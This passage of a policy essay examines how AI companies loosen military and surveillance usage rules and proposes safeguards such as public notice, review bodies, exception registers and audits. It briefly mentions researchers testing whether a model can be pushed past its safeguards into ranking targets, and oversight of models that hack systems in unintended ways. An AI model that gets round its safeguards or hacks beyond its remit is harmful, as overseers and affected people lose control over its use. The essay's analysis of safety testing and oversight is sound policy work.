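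Congress is probably more likely to pass rules on weapons than rules on bought data. Republicans on the Senate committee have already accepted the weapons text, while the Pentagon reportedly ended its talks with Anthropic because it wanted to keep access to commercial data. Democrats could put surveillance limits into the next defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto, but they would have to keep those limits in the bill through the final negotiations.

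### The case against contracts as policy

Until Congress acts, contracts remain the main source of limits beyond existing law. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and thinks it profoundly inadequate, whichever side gets its way. The public has no say in the contracts. She notes that OpenAI's surveillance terms changed in March because of a public backlash rather than a formal legal review.

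The supplier's legal remedies are also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute can usually claim only money, and under a prototype agreement like Anthropic's it has only the remedies it negotiated. If a Pentagon office used a model to map where people near a Texas army base worship, a ruling in the company's favour might come a year after the office had finished the map.

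Ending the contract doesn't undo the use either, and the developer may not be able to end it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

The Pentagon's contract requirements can also become de facto rules outside the military because it is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) pointed out. By March the General Services Administration had drafted a clause for civilian agencies that would stop AI systems from refusing analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A civilian agency such as a benefits office could then have the same all-lawful-purposes terms as the military without a vote in Congress.

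Procurement can still be useful if the government uses it to impose limits. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a state can turn its legal duties into technical requirements that influence a system's design before deployment. This is compatible with Tillipman's criticism, since Congress could, for example, require human control and the Pentagon could then specify in each contract how the supplier must provide it.

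Britain, unlike the United States, is a party to the treaty that requires states to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty falls on the British government whichever company supplies the technology, but it doesn't cover domestic surveillance. It is unclear whether British defence contracts accept limits set by AI suppliers. Britain is also trying to buy military AI faster. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines this effort alongside similar ones in Ukraine and the United States.

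Toh and Mullins see a deeper problem in the military's dependence on a few companies. They trace it to decades of outsourcing, during which the government lost much of its ability to build and maintain technology. The military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited means of inspecting the models and data behind its decisions. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its technical expertise, starting with the systems that hold its data, while still buying some commercial technology.

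The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. If Congress required records of how each target was selected, many of those records would presumably be in Palantir's system, and the government would need staff who could read them without the company's help.

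## Which procedures would make a revision trustworthy

People can trust a revision they dislike. If a company openly decided to sell targeting software, a pacifist might hate the decision and still accept that the company had made it honestly. To judge whether a revision was made honestly, outsiders need to know that a rule changed, what changed, why, and who decided. They also need a chance to object before the change takes effect, and some reason to expect that the company won't quietly reverse it later.

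No large AI company has all of these procedures for its military and surveillance rules. In a 2024 paper, the Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in the usage policies of 30 developers and concluded that the developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. He regarded the policies as an early form of self-regulation that already strongly affects the market.

Eight safeguards would help. Most of them already exist somewhere, though usually for another purpose.

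### Notice, with a chance to comment

OpenAI's ban on military use and Google's pledge on weapons both disappeared on the day the new text came out. With 30 days' notice, critics could have objected while the old rule still applied. Anthropic and OpenAI now give about a month's notice of changes to their public policies, but there is no sign that either asks the public for objections.

A 2019 European Union regulation on online platforms had a similar gap. Platforms had to give businesses that sell through a marketplace or app store at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and changes that broke this rule were void. But only those businesses had this right. Under a similar rule for AI, a contractor who uses a model would get notice, but the people the contractor is watching would not.

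Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone and responds to the important ones when it issues the final text. A court can strike down the rule if the agency skips these steps. The process often takes years, and it attracts fake comments. The New York attorney general found nearly 18 million among the 22 million submitted on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality.

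The act also exempts any "military or foreign affairs function" and matters relating to contracts. It waives the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect if the rule "relieves a restriction". The best-known model of public rulemaking therefore gives the least protection when a military rule is being loosened.

AI companies would do better to copy the comment stage and reverse that last exemption, so that only looser rules have to wait a month. A company that discovers people using its model to make nerve agents could still forbid it the same day. The procedure would delay some new business by a month, and the company would have to pay people to read the comments.

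### A marked comparison with a written reason

A marked comparison is a published copy of a policy that shows every deleted and added word. In January 2024, it would have shown "military and warfare" crossed out. Bai's memo noted a new ban on profanity in the names of custom chatbots but missed that deletion, which would have been hard to overlook in a marked comparison.

Anthropic already publishes such comparisons for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) gives a reason for each recent change and links to marked comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. A marked copy of a complete rewrite would show almost everything crossed out, so a table that pairs each old rule with its replacement, or shows that it was dropped, would work better.

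The history also contains some evidence that outside readers are useful. After version 3.0 appeared, readers pointed out two unclear passages, one of which defined how much AI would have to speed up progress before a threshold applied. Anthropic fixed both five weeks later.

Showing the changes between the old and new policies takes little work, because any word processor can do it. The written reason is harder to get right, because lawyers will probably make it bland. In 2024 OpenAI's reason was clarity. But even a bland reason, printed next to the crossed-out ban, would lead readers to ask how removing three words made the rule clearer.

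The company should also label each change as looser, stricter or neither, so that readers have a definite claim to check. Anthropic came close in 2025, when it wrote that its new police rules did not change what was allowed. Anyone who compared the old and new texts could see that this was wrong.

Developers should keep old rules online with the date and reason for their removal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does this for the company's safety goals. For example, it lists a goal on finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, with the original wording from 19 February 2026, the date Anthropic met the goal (6 October) and the date it came off the main list (19 October). Developers could easily keep a similar page for deleted prohibitions.

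### A named decision-maker

Google had not said who approved dropping its pledge on weapons when three senators wrote to Sundar Pichai to ask why it had done so. Pichai may well have been the right person to ask, but he hadn't signed the post announcing the new principles.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) clearly assigns responsibility for revising it. Changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised both the approval and the consultation in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, when it launched the policy, and has kept them through several rewrites.

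As a model for revising a usage policy, these rules are good at making clear who decides and fairly good at making clear why. They are weak at allowing for objections, because Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, leaving no time to object beforehand. The trust can advise against a change but can't block it.

Naming people has drawbacks. Dario Amodei became a target for the administration after he put his name to a refusal, and other executives will have noticed. Big decisions are also often collective, so a single name can be misleading. A company can avoid most of these problems by naming the office that gave final approval and the bodies it consulted. The chief executive is a public figure anyway, and junior staff can stay anonymous. The disclosure would also show readers which bodies were not involved, such as a board that never voted.

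### A review body that publishes its opinion

Meta's Oversight Board is probably the closest working model. Meta created it to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations only require a public response.

Meta's Oversight Board has often criticised the company that funds it, so company funding doesn't necessarily silence a reviewer. However, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025 without first asking the board for a public opinion. Three months later, the board said Meta had acted hastily and had not published any assessment of the effects on human rights.

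A review body for military rules would therefore need to be consulted automatically. A looser rule on weapons or surveillance could take effect only after the body had published its opinion, or after 30 days if it had not published one. The company could still ignore the opinion. Before Google deleted its ban on weapons in February 2025, such a body might have asked why cybersecurity work required the deletion when the old principles already allowed that work, and Google would have had to answer or visibly decline to.

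Choosing members is difficult, and Google's 2019 council collapsed over its membership within nine days. Anthropic's scaling policy has useful criteria for the outside reviewers of its risk reports, though it does not cover usage policies or government exceptions. Reviewers need relevant expertise and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The trust must approve them, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet.

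A review body without a veto can still give employees, customers and legislators a specific criticism to use if it publishes while the company can still change the text. If it sees the text only after the company has decided, critics can fairly say that it just makes the decision look better. Review also takes time and money, and some members would need security clearances, but these are less serious problems.

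### Public categories of government exceptions

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for national security customers allowed offensive cyber operations, and the public found out through a lawsuit. A public register of exceptions would have disclosed this. For each exception, the company would list the kind of agency, the clause of the public policy that no longer applied, the category of use, the date and the remaining limits, without describing operations.

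The categories have to be specific, because "national security" would cover everything from translating newspapers to selecting targets. Readers would learn much more from an entry such as "foreign intelligence agency; ban on tracking without consent lifted; ban on weapons design kept," and it wouldn't reveal whom the agency is tracking.

Some exceptions would be too sensitive even for that. The company could count them in a published total immediately and disclose their category after, say, two years, unless a cleared reviewer agreed to a longer delay. American telecoms and internet companies already report secret surveillance orders in a similar way. Since 2015 the law has let them give the number in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so readers learn the rough scale but nothing about the targets.

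Anthropic also promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its risk reports, and aims to give a brief reason. When outsiders review a report, they say whether they find the redactions reasonable. A company could apply the same rule to secret exceptions.

A register does tell an enemy a little about what a government's agencies can do, and governments will object to that. But Anthropic disclosed its work on foreign intelligence in 2024 and OpenAI published contract clauses in 2026, and there is no sign that either disclosure helped an adversary. The bigger drawback is that a company that adopts a register on its own may lose business, because an agency that dislikes publicity can buy from a supplier that doesn't keep one.

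### A higher threshold for loosening a rule

In one day, Google removed a pledge that had been in place for nearly seven years. The company could have required, for example, two thirds of Alphabet's directors to approve any looser rule on weapons or surveillance, while letting executives tighten the rules on their own.

Anthropic's scaling policy uses the same procedure for looser and stricter amendments, but it contains two ideas that could support a stricter procedure for looser ones. First, Anthropic says it will try to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. Second, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a risk report, but the board and the trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors create much of the same risk anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes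 this requirement as an additional commitment for special cases.

Companies justify military sales by arguing that a competitor will sign if they refuse. This may be true, but any company can say it about almost any contract, and each supplier that acts on it makes it more likely to be true for the next. It would be sensible to require more votes to approve a policy revision justified this way.

Demis Hassabis's worry about drawing lines in the wrong places applies here. A high threshold for relaxing rules would have protected the parts of OpenAI's old ban that blocked suicide prevention for veterans as well as the parts that blocked targeting. A company that knows it can't easily relax a rule may also write a vaguer one, using words like "appropriate". A partial answer is to let the threshold expire after a few years unless the board publicly renews it. Companies could then eventually correct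 a bad rule, but not as soon as a customer demands it.

The approval threshold also has to cover government exceptions, contracts and changes to the threshold itself. Otherwise the company can loosen its limits without changing its published policy. At Meta, even unanimous approval by the directors would mean little, because Mark Zuckerberg controls who sits on the board.

### Outside audit and Microsoft's review of 2025

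On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It said the recordings were kept on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had said in May, after an earlier review, that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a new review. On 25 September, while that review was still going on, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. The company disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

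The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and did not read the customer's files. The records showed, for example, how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. An auditor can therefore find signs of a breach without seeing the customer's secrets, which answers a common objection to auditing military customers.

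The timing is less encouraging. Journalists found a problem that Microsoft's first review had missed. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre soon after the first article appeared. Losing the service was a real penalty, but Microsoft couldn't delete what the unit had already copied. Microsoft also kept its other business with the Israeli military.

An auditor of OpenAI's Pentagon work could start with similar records. They might show that a particular office had sent the model 40 million rows of location data, though probably not why. The auditor would need a security clearance to find out more, and could then publish very little.

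Outside researchers can check some of the rest. In 2024, Klyman, Shayne Longpre and many co-authors proposed that AI companies give good-faith safety researchers a "safe harbor" from lawsuits and account bans. In 2025 they also proposed standard flaw reports and programmes to receive them. Such protection matters for military rules too, because a researcher testing whether Claude can be pushed into ranking targets may be breaking Anthropic's rule against bypassing its safeguards without permission. But researchers can only test the public version of a model, and the Pentagon's version may refuse less.

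### What auditors will check under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

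The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalising the industry's self-regulation, and reported that Amodei called it only "a start".

In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

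| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and try to convene an independent committee of the board |

No date requires an auditor to finish anything.

These audits probably won't cover usage policies. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes passages in which the controls concern models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and models that hack systems in unintended ways. The passages do not mention usage policies, government contracts or surveillance. Because the list of areas is introduced with "like", a company could add these subjects, but it is not required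 to.

The auditor's task of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended" creates another problem. If a company has agreed to let the Pentagon use its model for anything lawful, a classifier that lets a targeting request through is operating as intended. The auditor could approve the controls without asking whether the company had told the public about the agreement.

The officials following up on the accord also have little reason to widen it. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Both represent the companies' customers, so neither is likely to ask auditors how firmly the companies enforce limits on those customers.

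The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that an auditing firm might check controls it had helped to design. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they left out. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap.

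A company could close much of this gap by also asking its auditor whether every government exception has a recorded approval from someone with the authority to give it, and whether the safety settings on each government network match the contract. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. Adding the usage policy to that review presumably wouldn't cost much.

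Even a narrow review of that kind is worth having. In 2024 Anthropic reported several breaches of its scaling policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and judged that they posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but it was assessing its own compliance.

### Protected dissent

OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers has given its other staff a reason to keep quiet. Microsoft fired several employees over protests at its headquarters in August 2025, saying they had broken its rules. About a month later, it confirmed part of the reporting on Unit 8200. Some of the protesters had occupied Smith's office, which few employers would tolerate, but a company that wants staff to raise such concerns privately has to give them an effective way to do so.

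Anthropic's scaling policy has the best-developed rules of any document AI companies have published on revising their commitments. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

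These rules cover breaches of the scaling policy, so they wouldn't help an engineer who thinks a new government exception is permitted but wrong. The US State Department has had a channel for that kind of disagreement since 1971. Diplomats can send a dissent to the department's leaders, who have to reply, and department rules forbid retaliation. In July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. The secretary of state received the warning, but the channel couldn't make him change course before the government fell the next month.

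Before loosening a rule, an AI company could let employees file written dissents, give the dissents to the review body and publish a summary. Executives may fear leaks, especially of classified details, but an employee with a safe way to object has less reason to leak, and cleared reviewers could handle those details. The main drawback is that executives would have to read some wrong or badly argued complaints along with the good ones.

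### OpenAI's deletion of January 2024 under the full procedure

If OpenAI had followed all of these procedures when it dropped its ban on "military and warfare", it would have published a draft on 10 January, due to take effect on 9 February. The marked comparison would have shown the ban crossed out and labelled "looser".

OpenAI would then have needed to explain why it loosened the rule. Calling the new version "clearer" would not have been enough, so it would probably have had to mention its cybersecurity work with DARPA, which it acknowledged within a week when journalists asked. Heidy Khlaaf and Lucy Suchman could have sent OpenAI their criticisms as comments on a draft. Before February, OpenAI would have had to answer their main question, which was how the rule on harm would apply to a system that supports a weapon without being one.

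A review body could have recommended the narrower option of keeping the ban with exceptions for cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare. The directors would then have voted. OpenAI had only three at the time, so two could have met a two-thirds threshold. The vote would have been a weak check on Altman so soon after his return, but the public would at least have known it took place.

OpenAI might well have deleted the ban anyway. The procedure would have delayed the change by a month, which would hardly have mattered for a DARPA contest that ran until 2025. But the public would have known about the change before it applied, and OpenAI would have had to justify choosing the broad version over a narrower one. Because of the register, OpenAI would also have had to decide in December 2024 whether the Anduril partnership on drone defence needed an exception.

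### OpenAI's contract of February 2026 under the full procedure

The Pentagon agreement is a much harder test because OpenAI was negotiating with a customer that wanted a quick answer and kept most of the text secret.

| Safeguard | What it would have required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Publishing the main limits on 27 February and signing on 29 March | The Pentagon might have refused to wait |
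| Marked comparison and reason | Setting the contract's terms beside the public usage policy | Readers see which public bans no longer apply |
| Named decision-maker | Naming Altman and anyone else who approved | Altman was already known, the board's role was not |
| Review body | Comparing each red line with the clause meant to protect it | Finds the gap on bought data |
| Register of exceptions | An entry for "all lawful purposes", with excluded agencies | Shows whether the exclusion is a contract term |
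| Higher threshold | A vote by two thirds of the directors | Probably passes, but leaves a record |
| Outside audit | Checking months later what cleared staff can see and stop | Useful, though mostly secret |
| Protected dissent | Written objections before signing | Caitlin Kalinowski could have objected without resigning |

The review would have been the most valuable step. On 28 February OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract made "explicit" that lawful use did not cover it. The published clauses did not use the phrase "mass domestic surveillance", and OpenAI addressed the gap they left on purchased data only after outside critics had pointed it out.

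A reviewer with a clearance could have found the gap before OpenAI signed. Someone who knows surveillance law needs perhaps an afternoon to read two paragraphs and ask where the red line is. When a 30-day review is impossible, a 72-hour review would still catch mistakes like this one.

OpenAI could probably also have taken 30 days. The president gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and OpenAI's models were not yet running on the classified networks. The urgency came mostly from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which OpenAI said it wanted to calm. Still, xAI might have taken a larger share of the work if OpenAI had insisted on a month, and OpenAI's executives couldn't know that the Pentagon would accept better terms three days later.

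OpenAI followed part of the procedure in reverse. It signed its military contract first, then published, received objections and changed the text. The result was better than if it had published nothing, which suggests that public comment can improve even a military contract.

### Secrecy, speed and government compulsion

No procedure can let the public check a classified use. A cleared auditor can review it and report that the company kept its promises, but the public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Delayed publication helps historians and perhaps the next Congress, but not a person whose movements an agency is analysing now.

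Any workable procedure must allow for urgent changes, but people also use emergency exceptions when there is no emergency. American agencies may skip the public comment stage for "good cause". The Government Accountability Office found that between 2003 and 2010 they issued about 35% of major rules without first publishing a proposal, often citing that exception. An AI company could limit this abuse by letting an emergency exception expire after 30 days unless the board confirms it in public, though a military could still use a targeting system extensively in that time.

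Compulsion is the hardest of the three. If the government uses the Defense Production Act to demand a model without restrictions, a two-thirds board vote against the demand doesn't change the company's legal duty. The company can go to court, as Anthropic did over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but it may lose part of its business while it waits for a ruling.

Openness can make a company easier to punish. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's stated limits when it ruled against the company, and a public register of refusals would give the government more such evidence. A company can promise to tell the public, where the law allows, when it has loosened a rule under a government order, but only Congress or the courts can protect it from punishment for refusing.
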